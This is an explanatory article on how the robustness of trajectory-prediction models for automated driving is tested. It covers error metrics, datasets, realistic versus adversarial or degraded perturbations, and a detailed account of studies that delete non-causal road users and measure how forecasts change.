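# Realistic and adversarial changes to test data for trajectory prediction in driving

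## How a trajectory predictor works and how its error is measured

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, means estimating where the road users around an automated vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A road user is any vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the scene (most papers write "agent"), and the target is the one whose future the model is forecasting. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and researchers usually judge them by how closely their forecasts match what the recorded road users did next. A model can score well on such recordings and still fail when its input differs somewhat from its training data. To find out how easily this happens, researchers make deliberate changes to recorded scenes, called perturbations, and measure how the error changes.

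In an automated vehicle, perception software detects objects in camera images and lidar data (laser range measurements) and links the detections over time into tracks. The predictor extends each track into the future, and the planner uses these forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes the forecasts as essential to that choice because they reveal hazards early. A perception fault gives the predictor wrong input, and a wrong forecast can lead the planner to brake unnecessarily or pull out in front of a car.

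### Inputs and outputs

The main input is the past trajectory of the target, a list of its states at fixed time intervals. A state contains a position and often also velocity, heading, size and type of road user. Most predictors also use the past trajectories of other road users and a map with features such as lane centres, lane boundaries and crosswalks. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) treat only the target's current state and the list of future times as required inputs, and the rest as optional.

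Two models in that benchmark, MotionCNN and MultiPath++, receive the same scene in different forms. MotionCNN receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 25 layers. Three layers show the road, eleven show the target's past and current positions, and eleven show those of all other road users. The image contains no velocities, so the network has to infer speed from the spacing of successive positions. MultiPath++ receives the states as numbers, including speed and heading.

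Some models output a single path, while others output several, each with a probability, because the same past motion can precede a left turn, a right turn or a stop. The benchmark built on Waymo's driving data requires six paths per target and a likelihood for each, according to *MotionLM* (2023). In a typical model, an encoder condenses the scene into an internal numerical description, and a decoder turns that description into paths and confidence scores.

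Every recording used to train such a model contains only one future, although several were possible. The common remedy is to correct only the predicted path closest to the recorded one. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Mode-as-Sequence* centres on the problem of learning from a single recorded future, point out that this remedy often leaves a model with near-duplicate paths and confidence scores that rank them poorly.

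### The target-centred frame

Before the data reach the network, developers commonly re-express the whole scene from the target's point of view. They subtract the target's last observed position $p_0$ from every position $p$ in the scene, map included, and then rotate everything by the target's heading $\theta_0$:

$$p' = R(-\theta_0)\,(p - p_0)$$

Here $R$ is the two-dimensional rotation matrix. If the target is at (100, 50) facing north and a second car is at (100, 70), subtracting the target's position puts the second car at (0, 20). Rotation then puts it at (20, 0), which means 20 metres straight ahead. A further step scales all quantities to a common range.

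After this shift and rotation, a left turn looks the same in every street and from every compass direction, so the network needs to learn it only once. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues say the practice is used because it reduces model complexity and shortens training. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) applies the same shift and rotation to short pieces of a trajectory, so that its model can reuse one pattern of motion at different places and orientations. However, the whole scene then depends on one position and one angle, and an error in the last heading rotates every lane and neighbour by the same amount.

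### ADE, FDE and minADE

Let $y_t$ be the true position of the target at future step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted one, and $T$ the number of steps. The average displacement error and the final displacement error are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert$$

where the bars denote straight-line distance, normally in metres. For a model that outputs $K$ paths, researchers compute the ADE of each and keep the smallest:

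$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^{k}_t - y_t \rVert$$

Likewise, the minFDE is the smallest FDE. Published figures are averages of these values over all targets in the test data.

Suppose a car drives straight at 5 metres per step, and a model predicts two paths for it. Path A slows and bends left, while Path B goes straight but lags behind the car.

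| Step | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 m | (2, 0) | 3 m |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 m | (7, 0) | 3 m |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (12, 4) | 5 m | (12, 0) | 3 m |

Path A has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 m and an FDE of 5 m. Path B has 3 m for both. The minADE is therefore 2 m, from path A, a turn the car never made, and the minFDE is 3 m, from path B.

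The minADE does not depend on the probabilities. If the model had given path A a probability of 10% and path B 90%, the minADE would still be 2 m. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but use the measure because it can compare models that output probabilities with models that do not. Waymo ranks its public leaderboard by soft mAP, which does depend on the order of the confidence scores, as Waymo's *Motion Prediction* explains. Other measures count how often predicted paths leave the road or collide with a neighbour. Such a path can have the same ADE as a harmless one.

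### The constant-velocity baseline

The simplest predictor assumes that the target will keep its present speed and direction. With current position $x_0$ and velocity $v_0$, the predicted position after a time $t$ is

$$\hat{x}_t = x_0 + t\,v_0$$

The constant velocity model requires no training and no map, but it is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat on pedestrians. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared it with leading neural networks of the time on five recorded scenes. Its mean ADE was 0.39 m, against 0.44 m and 0.45 m for the two best networks that output a single path. The gaps were widest in a scene named Hotel, where most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other four. A plain feed-forward network trained on those four had an ADE of 1.59 m there, compared with 0.27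 m for the constant velocity model. Schöller and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the layout of the training scenes.

Their study also shows how much scoring only the best of several forecasts can overstate a model's accuracy. They added random variation to the direction of the constant-velocity forecast, drew 20 paths and kept the best. The mean ADE fell from 0.39 m to 0.28 m, although the random variation added no information about pedestrians.

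For vehicles, however, learned models had lower errors than constant velocity, at least in the Waymo data. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues measured a minADE of 8.83 m for constant velocity over eight seconds. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes past positions one after another, reached 5.16 m without map or neighbour data. MotionCNN reached 1.39 m and MultiPath++ 1.34 m. Part of the gap comes from the test, because MotionCNN and MultiPath++ output several paths while constant velocity outputs only one, and Waymo deliberately favours targets that do not move in a straight line at constant speed.

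The constant-velocity baseline is also useful in perturbation tests because deleting the map, the neighbours or the older part of the past trajectory cannot affect it, as it uses none of them. If a learned model does worse than this baseline on altered data, its additional inputs are making its predictions worse.

### How a perturbation test proceeds

The researcher first runs a trained model on unaltered test scenes and records its minADE. Next comes the change to the input, which may stand for another scene that could occur or for a fault in the data about the same scene. The model then predicts again, with no further training, and the researcher compares the new forecasts with the true future. That future usually remains the recorded one, so the comparison is fair only if the change would not have led the target to behave differently. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report the outcome as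 a difference and as a relative difference:

$$\Delta = \text{minADE}_{\text{perturbed}} - \text{minADE}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \%\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\Delta}{\text{minADE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Δ can be small even when the forecasts change a lot, because minADE counts only the closest path. In the example above, suppose that deleting the map raises the ADE of path A from 2 m to 8 m and leaves that of path B at 3 m. Path B is now the closest, so the minADE rises from 2 m to 3 m, which makes Δ 1 m and %Δ 50%. If the deletion had worsened only path B, the minADE would not have changed, even if the model had rated path B far more likely than path A.

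The percentage increase in error depends heavily on the model's original error. On the Waymo data, an increase of one metre is 11% for constant velocity and 75% for MultiPath++, so the more accurate model looks more fragile even though the increase in metres is the same. Some forecasts also improve when the input gets worse, which cancels out part of the increase when errors are averaged. For that reason, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also examined the change in error for each trajectory separately, and other researchers take the absolute change in each scene before averaging.

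### The main datasets

Five collections of recordings recur in this research.

- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds from six US cities, with maps, vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, at 10 states per second (10 Hz). Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, introduced it. Predictors receive one second of past and forecast eight.
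- nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore with detailed maps. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, had experts label the objects at 2 Hz.
- The ApolloScape trajectory data come from Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *TrafficPredict*, and show cars, bicycles and pedestrians mixing in city traffic. *SCOUT* (2021) lists 53 minutes for training and 50 for testing, from rush hours in Beijing, at 2 Hz.
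- NGSIM covers vehicles only, mostly on US motorways. Fixed video cameras supplied the position of each one every tenth of a second, according to the official record, *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*.
- ETH and UCY are two sets of pedestrian videos that researchers normally use together, with 1,950 people in five scenes. The usual test gives a model eight positions over 3.2 seconds and asks for the next twelve, at 2.5 Hz.

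Errors from different datasets are not comparable, because an eight-second forecast for a car can be off by much more than a 4.8-second forecast for a pedestrian. The sampling rate also matters, especially for tests that shift past positions. Moving a single recorded position by half a metre adds an apparent acceleration of 4 m/s² at 2 Hz, which a car could achieve, but an impossible 100 m/s² at 10 Hz.

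The Waymo tracks are also cleaner than those a car can produce while driving. Ettinger and colleagues made them with an offline labelling system that could use the full sensor recording, including later moments, so that models could learn behaviour instead of sensor noise. A low error on these data therefore does not show how well a model works with the output of a vehicle's own perception software. Waymo withholds the futures of its official test scenes, so Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues set aside a third of the validation scenes for their perturbation tests, with 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists as targets.

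### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

The models at the top of the benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 are mostly transformers that take roads and tracks as lists of points instead of images. Many of them decode several complete paths at once. One example is Parallel ModeSeq, with which Zhou and colleagues won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. DONUT and MoCAR instead build each path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. MotionCNN, which takes images as input, and the plain LSTM belong to earlier stages of the field, and MultiPath++ dates from 2022.

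## What counts as a realistic change and what counts as degraded data

Researchers classify perturbations in several ways. The kind of change affects whether the recorded future is still the right answer, and so how to interpret the test results.

### Complementing and disruptive perturbations

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues call a perturbation complementing if it simulates unrecorded data that one could expect in reality, and disruptive if it makes the input data less reliable. Their two examples of complementing perturbations are deleting irrelevant road users such as parked cars, as Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did in *Causal Agents*, and crafting a new past trajectory that misleads the predictor. Their typical example of a disruptive perturbation is simulated sensor noise.

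A perturbation can be both realistic and adversarial. Researchers search for crafted trajectories because they do harm, but a driver could in principle drive such a path, for example by drifting slightly towards the edge of the lane before a turn. The search picks the most harmful of the paths that its limits allow. Whether a particular crafted trajectory is realistic depends on those limits, because a path that needs an impossible acceleration does not describe any scene that could occur.

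Disruptive perturbations can be realistic too. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues chose theirs after running prediction models in a real vehicle, where they saw missing road information, road users detected so late that only one observation existed, and large heading errors. They criticise earlier tests for adding a constant offset or random noise, often from a Gaussian distribution, without justifying its size. If the simulated noise does not resemble what a vehicle encounters, the measured loss of accuracy will not apply on the road. Their heading test uses an error of 90 degrees to represent an extreme case, so the kind of fault is real but the error is probably larger than usual.

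Some researchers avoid this difficulty by starting from data that are already imperfect. In *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025), the past positions of surrounding people come from first-person video and contain its errors, and a mask marks the time steps without a valid observation. Only the robot's own past positions are clean, because they come from odometry, its record of its own movement. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins et al., 2026) also uses imperfect tracks, and gives the predictor an estimate of each observation's uncertainty so that it can rely less on the doubtful ones.

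### Natural and adversarial robustness

Hagenus and colleagues instead distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness in their survey. Adversarial robustness is robustness to small, worst-case changes to the input. Testing it requires an attack model, which specifies what an attacker may change and by how much. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that respect the physical limits of real vehicles and reflect normal driving instead of adversarial manoeuvres.

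The two schemes differ on how to classify a crafted trajectory that a real car could drive. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues group it with the removal of parked cars, as something one could expect in reality. In their survey, Hagenus and colleagues place it under adversarial robustness, the counterpart of natural robustness. But they also want attacks to be physically feasible and close to normal driving, and they describe attacks as a way to find the "most realistic yet worst cases", which overlaps with their own definition of natural robustness.

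A missing map doesn't fit well under either of the survey's terms, adversarial robustness or natural robustness. Removing the map involves no search for the worst case, and the survey defines natural robustness in terms of how vehicles drive, which a missing map does not change. However, the survey introduces tests on perturbed data in general as a way to assess adversarial robustness.

Hagenus and colleagues repeat the distinction between complementing and disruptive perturbations, but they group the methods by what the researcher does to the data. This puts the three vehicle faults from the benchmark in three different groups.

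| Change to the test data | Complementing or disruptive | Group in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Delete parked cars | Complementing | Removal of agents |
| Delete all but the target's last observation (late detection) | Disruptive | Removal of agents |
| Turn the target's last heading by 90 degrees | Disruptive | Geometric transformations |
| Delete the map | Disruptive | Contextual map perturbations |
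| Craft a misleading past trajectory | Complementing | Adversarial attacks |

Late detection is grouped with the deletion of parked cars because both remove recorded positions. This makes sense for writing the test code, since the two operations are nearly the same, but it is less helpful for interpreting the results. Deleting parked cars changes the street itself, while late detection only reduces the information the predictor has about it.

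The survey's map group also mixes realistic changes with degraded data. It includes realistic new versions of a scene that a car might meet, which a generative model produces to make predictors fail. It also includes deleted maps and small harmful changes to the way a map is encoded, both of which describe the existing road badly.

### What a change represents and how researchers choose it

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks two questions separately. One is whether the altered data represent another scene or a worse measurement of the same scene. The other is how the researcher chose the change, which could be by a fixed rule, at random or by searching for the worst case. "Disruptive" answers the question about what the data represent, and "adversarial" answers the question about selection. The two questions together give four combinations:

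| | Fixed rule or random draw | Search for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Another scene that could occur** | The same street without its parked cars | A past trajectory that a car could drive, crafted to mislead the predictor |
| **A worse measurement of the same scene** | A missing map | Small changes to the encoding of the map, selected to harm the forecast |

This table is an interpretation of the examples in these papers, not a published taxonomy. The bottom right cell contains the least familiar kind of test. Hagenus and colleagues describe attacks that change the encoded map a network receives but not the road. The attacker has to keep the changes small to avoid notice.

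The size of an error means different things depending on how the researcher chose the change. Deleting the map from every test scene shows how much accuracy a model loses on average without a map. Searching for the most harmful change within the limits of the attack model shows the largest error the search found, which may be smaller than the largest possible. It doesn't show how often such a case would occur in traffic, so averages from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

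The same altered numbers can sometimes fit either row of the table. If a researcher moves one past position of a car half a metre to the left, the change can represent a car that really drove there or an error by the tracking software. Deleting a parked car can represent a scene without that car or a failure of the perception software to detect it. The predictor receives the same input and makes the same forecast under either interpretation, but the correct answer can differ, so the researcher has to decide what the change represents before scoring the forecast.

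### When the recorded future is still correct

If only the measurement is worse, the recorded future is still correct. A fault in another vehicle's perception software, for instance, does not change what the target did next. *OccStress* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, accordingly uses the clean recorded sequence as the reference for its tests with directly corrupted input.

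However, the degraded input may no longer contain enough information to predict that future. For example, if a car brakes from 10 to 6 metres per second as it approaches a junction, the braking suggests that it will turn. If a late detection leaves only the last observation, the input includes the car's current speed but not the fact that it has been slowing down. Perhaps half of the cars seen at that speed and place turn, and the rest drive straight on. Even an ideal predictor could not determine which this car will do, so some increase in error is unavoidable.

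A rise in error on degraded data thus reflects both the lost information and how the model handles the loss. The test alone does not separate these effects, but a second predictor can help. Suppose a model's ADE rises from 1 m to 4 m when the map is missing, and another predictor with the same reduced input achieves 2.5 m on the same scenes. The first model's error was then at least 1.5 m higher than it needed to be. The constant velocity model can serve as the second predictor, although a learned model trained without maps will usually be a stricter comparison.

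When the scene itself changes, the recorded future is correct only if the target would have behaved in the same way, a condition that Roelofs and colleagues state formally. Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the recorded future of the target, $\Delta X$ the change, and $f$ the true relationship between a scene and what the target does in it. The change leaves the correct answer intact if

$$f(X + \Delta X) = f(X) = Y$$

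Roelofs and colleagues call a change that meets this condition a non-causal perturbation. The $f$ in the equation stands for how the driver would really have behaved, not for the predictor. Nobody can write it down as a formula, so someone has to judge whether the condition holds. For their deletion test, they asked human labellers to make that judgement.

They write the predictor as $\hat{f}$ and call it robust if it satisfies a matching condition for every non-causal change:

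$$\hat{f}(X + \Delta X) = \hat{f}(X) = \hat{Y}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted future. The equation with $f$ checks whether the test is fair, and the equation with $\hat{f}$ checks whether the predictor passes it. Passing does not make a forecast accurate, since a model can also make the same wrong forecast twice.

Suppose a test deletes a car parked at the far end of a car park. The driver on the road would have done the same without it, so the condition holds. If the predictor's error rises, its forecast must have depended on a car that had no influence on the driver. Deleting the car also removes no necessary information, so the rise is much stronger evidence of a fault in the predictor than a similar rise after a late detection.

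Suppose a car waits for a pedestrian at a crossing for the whole eight seconds of the recorded future. Without the pedestrian, the driver would probably have moved off. If the pedestrian is deleted from the data and a predictor then forecasts a steady 5 metres per second, the forecast is sensible, but it will be about 20 m from the recorded positions on average. The error rises because the predictor responded correctly to the pedestrian's absence. Roelofs and colleagues deleted influential road users partly to check that models do respond to their absence.

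The survey by Hagenus and colleagues intuitively describes robustness as giving consistent outputs when the past trajectory changes slightly. The pedestrian example shows that this description needs the condition on $f$, because a consistent forecast is a mistake if the correct answer changes.

The meaning of the 20 m error also depends on what the deletion of the pedestrian represents. If the perception software had missed a pedestrian who was really there, the car would still have waited, and the recorded future would be correct. The error would then be a real prediction error that could affect the planner. But the predictor's input would have contained no direct evidence of why the car stopped, so much of the fault would lie in the perception software.

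### Crafted trajectories and mirrored scenes

Crafted past trajectories are harder to judge than deletions, because they alter the target's motion. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car about to turn left across the path of an automated vehicle. An attack alters the car's past positions so that the model no longer predicts the turn. If the altered positions have the car moving too fast or badly placed to turn left, a different prediction is correct. The test would still count it as a large error, because the recorded car did turn left.

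Schumann and colleagues argue that the recorded future is then no longer connected to the altered past, and that comparing it with the forecast gives no meaningful information about robustness. They propose altering the future along with the past, within limits that preserve the original manoeuvre. In the survey, Hagenus and colleagues raise the related concern that after a large change to the past trajectory, it is unclear whether the forecast changed because the model is vulnerable or because the past now means something different.

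A researcher could defend such a test by treating the altered positions as tracking errors. In that case the real car did turn left, and the recorded future is correct again. But the conclusion would then be about corrupted tracking data instead of a driver who deceives the predictor. Real trackers also may not make errors in that pattern, since the researcher found it by searching for the greatest harm.

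In some tests, the correct answer changes in a way that the researcher can calculate. Rotating or mirroring a scene is the usual example, and Hagenus and colleagues note that such transformations apply to the true future as well as the input. If $M$ is the operation that swaps left and right, the condition becomes

$$f(MX) = M f(X) = MY$$

Mirroring a scene turns a recorded left turn into a right turn, so the predictor should forecast a right turn. This assumes that drivers in the mirrored scene would behave as mirror images of the recorded drivers. The assumption is reasonable for the geometry of a turn, but mirroring a US street also puts traffic on the left.

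Even when the recorded future remains correct, it is only one of the possible futures. If a harmless deletion makes the model switch from the recorded right turn to a left turn, its error rises sharply. The change is unjustified, but the new forecast may be just as plausible as the old one. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compare the forecasts from before and after the deletion directly. This measures how much the forecast moved without treating the recorded future as the only right one, but it does not show whether the new forecast is better or worse.

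### Classifications from 2025 and 2026

The more recent *OccStress* divides tests with degraded data more finely, separating failures that start in the perception software from failures of the forecasting model when it receives a corrupted input. Its five groups of corruption include measurement faults such as missing parts of objects and wrong object labels. One group, however, mirrors the scene to imitate a switch between left-hand and right-hand traffic, producing a scene that could occur in another country.

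In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for dividing existing recordings into training and test scenes. A characterization function describes each scene by some property, such as the shape of its roads or how dangerous it is. A splitting function then decides which scenes to withhold from training. The scheme separates what varies between scenes from how the researcher selects the test cases, much as the two questions behind the four-cell table do. But it classifies differences between sets of scenes, and only one of its three benchmarks alters the scenes. The other two use unchanged recordings, so there is no need to argue that the recorded future is still correct. Navarro and colleagues see this as an advantage over adversarial tests, where a loss of accuracy may come from implausible simulated motion instead of a weakness in the model.

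BackgroundAgents, the benchmark that does alter scenes, uses human labels from Roelofs and colleagues to identify road users that do not affect the recording vehicle. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most of these road users for testing and hides those road users in the test scenes. Wayformer, a transformer-based predictor, had a minADE of 0.92 m on unaltered validation scenes, which have fewer such road users, and 1.13 m on the altered test scenes, an increase of 23%. With an ordinary random split, the increase from validation to test was under 1%.

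Hiding the road users cannot explain all of this. Navarro and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that receives neither the map nor any neighbours, so hiding neighbours cannot affect its forecasts. Its minADE still rose by 6%, from 4.82 m to 5.13 m. The withheld scenes must therefore be harder to predict for some other reason, which may also explain part of Wayformer's larger increase.

The baseline also scored higher than Wayformer on stability (0.954 against 0.917), which measures how well a model keeps its accuracy when the scenes change. Yet the baseline's error on the altered scenes was more than four times Wayformer's. Like a percentage increase in error, the stability score can make a weak model look better than it is, so Navarro and colleagues report a separate score for quality. Isolating the effect of hiding road users would require running the same scenes with and without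 them, as Roelofs and colleagues did.

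## Removing road users that do not affect the outcome

Roelofs and colleagues ran each predictor twice on the same recorded scenes, first with every road user present and then without those that had no influence on the target. A robust predictor should make almost the same forecast both times, but every model's forecasts changed. The change in error was small in most scenes, but in a few it reached several metres.

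### How people labelled the road users

Five people viewed each 20-second recording from Waymo's validation data in a three-dimensional web viewer to mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way", at any time in the recording. This included road users who might plausibly have done something the driver had to allow for, even if they never did it. Labellers who were unsure had to include the road user.

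A road user counts as causal if any of the five labellers marked it. This rule errs towards keeping road users because keeping an irrelevant parked car only makes the test slightly milder, whereas deleting a pedestrian who made the driver brake would make the recorded future the wrong answer. Of the causal road users, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so a majority vote would have produced a noticeably smaller group.

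On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal, and in 93% of scenes the share was below 30%. Causal road users were on average 28.4 m from the automated vehicle, compared with 49.4 m for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal and pedestrians the least. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists usually share the road with the vehicle, while many pedestrians are on the pavement.

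The target in this study is the automated vehicle that made the recording. The researchers collected labels only for this target because its cameras and lidar record the street only from its own position. In normal use, however, a predictor forecasts the other road users, while the planner decides what the vehicle itself will do. The results apply to forecasts of other cars only if the models use neighbours similarly when forecasting those cars. The labels also describe what would influence a human driver, so the test assumes that the automated vehicle responded to the same things.

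### The four deletions

Each recorded state in the Waymo data has a flag that marks it as valid. To delete a road user, Roelofs and colleagues set this flag to false at every time step, and they checked that each model then disregarded the data. They made four altered versions of the validation scenes:

- one without any of the non-causal road users;
- one without a random selection of non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones;
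- one without static road users, meaning those whose recorded position changes by no more than 0.1 m;
- one without the causal road users.

If a scene has 40 neighbours and five of them are causal, the first version removes the 35 non-causal road users and the second removes only five of those 35. The fourth removes the five causal ones. Because the second and fourth versions remove the same number of road users, comparing them shows whether a model responds more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones.

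Removing stationary road users needs no labels, but it also removes some causal ones, such as a car stopped in the lane ahead. Removing causal road users only tests whether models respond to relevant neighbours, because the recorded future may no longer be correct without them.

### Why the average hides the changes

Removing the non-causal road users raised the mean minADE of MultiPath++ by 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. (Both values are far below the 1.34 m that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues measured for MultiPath++, partly because Roelofs and colleagues averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds and forecast only the automated vehicle.) The model's mAP, which also depends on its confidence scores, fell from 0.554 to 0.524. These losses are modest, but the minADE improved in 43% of the scenes, and those improvements cancelled most of the deterioration in the others.

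The following invented example has the same problem in four scenes:

| Scene | minADE before deletion | minADE after deletion | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | +0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | −0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 3 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 | 0.60 m | 0.50 m | −0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Mean | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0 m | 0.15 m |

The mean error is 0.40 m before and after, although the error changed in three of the four scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the change in each scene before averaging over all $n$ scenes:

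$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\, \text{minADE}_i^{\text{perturbed}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}} \,\right|$$

In the example this gives 0.15 m, or 37.5% of the original mean error. For MultiPath++ on the real data it was 0.141 m, also 37.5%.

In these averages, the losses and gains add up to 0.141 m per scene, and the losses exceed the gains by 0.019 m, so the losses are 0.080 m and the gains 0.061 m per scene. The average gain in the 43% of scenes that improved is about 0.14 m, and the average loss in the remaining scenes is about the same. Deleting the irrelevant road users made the forecasts of MultiPath++ worse only a little more often than it made them better.

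A forecast that improves after the deletion can also reveal a fault, because it means the model did worse when it had more information. In one scene, SceneTransformer, another of the tested models, failed to predict that the vehicle would drive straight on, possibly because of a non-causal road user in front of it. After the deletion, one of the model's predicted paths went straight.

However, the absolute measure also counts shifts that don't matter in practice. If a forecast moves a few centimetres in a random direction, its error will rise in some scenes and fall in others, and every change adds to the total. The 37.5% therefore describes how much the error varied, while the loss of accuracy was 5%.

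The change was 0.1 m or less in most scenes. In a few it exceeded 1 m, and the largest changes reached 8 m, more than the width of two traffic lanes. These rare cases matter more for planning than the average does, because a 5 cm shift will hardly affect when a vehicle brakes.

### Comparing the predicted paths directly

To compare the forecasts from before and after the deletion without using the recorded future, Roelofs and colleagues laid a grid of half-metre squares over the scene and noted which squares the six predicted paths crossed. If $A$ is the set of squares before the deletion and $B$ the set afterwards, the overlap, known as intersection over union (IoU), is

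$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An IoU of 1 means the paths cross the same squares, and 0 means they share none. The researchers first filled in the paths to 100 positions per second, because at ten per second a car travelling at 20 m/s would move 2 m between positions and skip most of the squares on its way.

For example, a single predicted path might run straight ahead for 40 m and cross 80 squares. If the model predicts a stop after 20 m when the parked cars are removed, the new path crosses only 40 of those squares, and the IoU is 0.5. If the new path covers the same 40 m but the car brakes later, the IoU is still 1, because the measure does not account for timing. It also does not account for the probability of each path.

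By this measure, the models responded least to deleting a few non-causal road users and much more to deleting all the non-causal or all the causal ones. This pattern matches the changes in minADE, so the sensitivity does not come only from scoring forecasts against a single recorded future.

Another measure was the distance between the most similar pair of paths, one from each forecast. For Wayformer, it was 0.014 m after deleting the non-causal road users and 0.016 m after deleting the causal ones, the lowest values of any model. Roelofs and colleagues point out that Wayformer may respond less to deletions in general. The measure can also stay low when five of the six paths move, as long as one stays in place.

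### Differences between models and deletions

MultiPath++ and Wayformer use the target-centred frame, while SceneTransformer uses one global frame. The researchers trained all three to forecast only the automated vehicle, and also trained versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer on all targets. One of these SceneTransformer versions is marginal, meaning it forecasts each road user separately, and another is joint, meaning it forecasts them together. The last four columns of the table give the mean absolute change in minADE, in metres.

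| Model | Original minADE | All non-causal deleted | Equal number of non-causal deleted | Static deleted | Causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.153 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.122 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| MultiPath++, all targets | 0.900 | 0.226 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| SceneTransformer, all targets, marginal | 0.305 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.091 |
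| SceneTransformer, all targets, joint | 0.493 | 0.170 | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.207 |

The most robust model depends on the measure. When all non-causal road users were removed, SceneTransformer's error changed the least in metres. As a share of the original error, the version of MultiPath++ trained on all targets changed the least, by 25.1%. But that version also had the largest change in metres, and its percentage is low only because its original error was high. The error of the joint SceneTransformer, which forecasts all road users together, changed by 34.5%, compared with 26.6% for the marginal version. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that joint forecasting leads the model to give more weight to irrelevant neighbours.

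Averaged over the models, the change was 0.145 m after removing the causal road users and 0.131 m after removing the non-causal ones, although the non-causal group is several times larger. When equal numbers were removed, the change for non-causal road users was 0.051 m, about a third of the change for causal ones. A single non-causal road user therefore affected the forecasts much less than a single causal one, and most of the sensitivity to non-causal road users appeared only when many were removed at once.

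Deleting static road users, such as parked cars, even improved the average accuracy of some models. For example, the minADE of the joint SceneTransformer fell from 0.493 m to 0.462 m.

All models became more sensitive as the share of neighbours deleted grew and as the vehicle's speed increased. Wayformer changed little when the deleted road users were all far away, but SceneTransformer tended to be more sensitive to distant ones. Roelofs and colleagues think this may be because SceneTransformer uses a global frame, in which distant road users have large coordinate values.

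### Possible causes

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four explanations and describe their evidence as preliminary.

One explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. The researchers trained MultiPath++ for a million steps, although its error on the validation data had begun to rise after 210,000. In one scene, the overfitted model's most likely path had the vehicle slowing down for no reason after the deletion, even though the road was emptier. Training on more data also reduced the effect of deletions. The absolute change in error was 37% of the original error with 10% of the training scenes, and 25% with all of them.

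*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. It measures how much each neighbour helped or harmed the forecasts of QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes. Harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect on the validation scenes than on the training scenes, as one would expect if the model had learned to use irrelevant neighbours in ways that worked only for the scenes it was trained on.

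A second explanation is that the altered scenes are unlike anything in the training data. A busy junction that loses nearly nine tenths of its road users may look like a scene that Waymo seldom recorded. Larger deletions have a larger effect, which fits this explanation but fits overfitting just as well, since deleting more road users also removes more of the coincidences that the model had learned. Training on scenes with some road users missing reduced the sensitivity, but either explanation could account for that too. Comparing altered scenes with equally empty unaltered ones could separate the two. If the model is accurate on the unaltered scenes, emptiness alone can't be the problem.

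The models may also use other cars to work out where the road is, even though every model received a detailed map. After one deletion, some of the paths MultiPath++ predicted turned right in the middle of a straight road. In another scene, SceneTransformer predicted a right turn that was much too wide, perhaps because the stationary cars in the cross street were missing. These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers found them by looking through the scenes with the largest changes.

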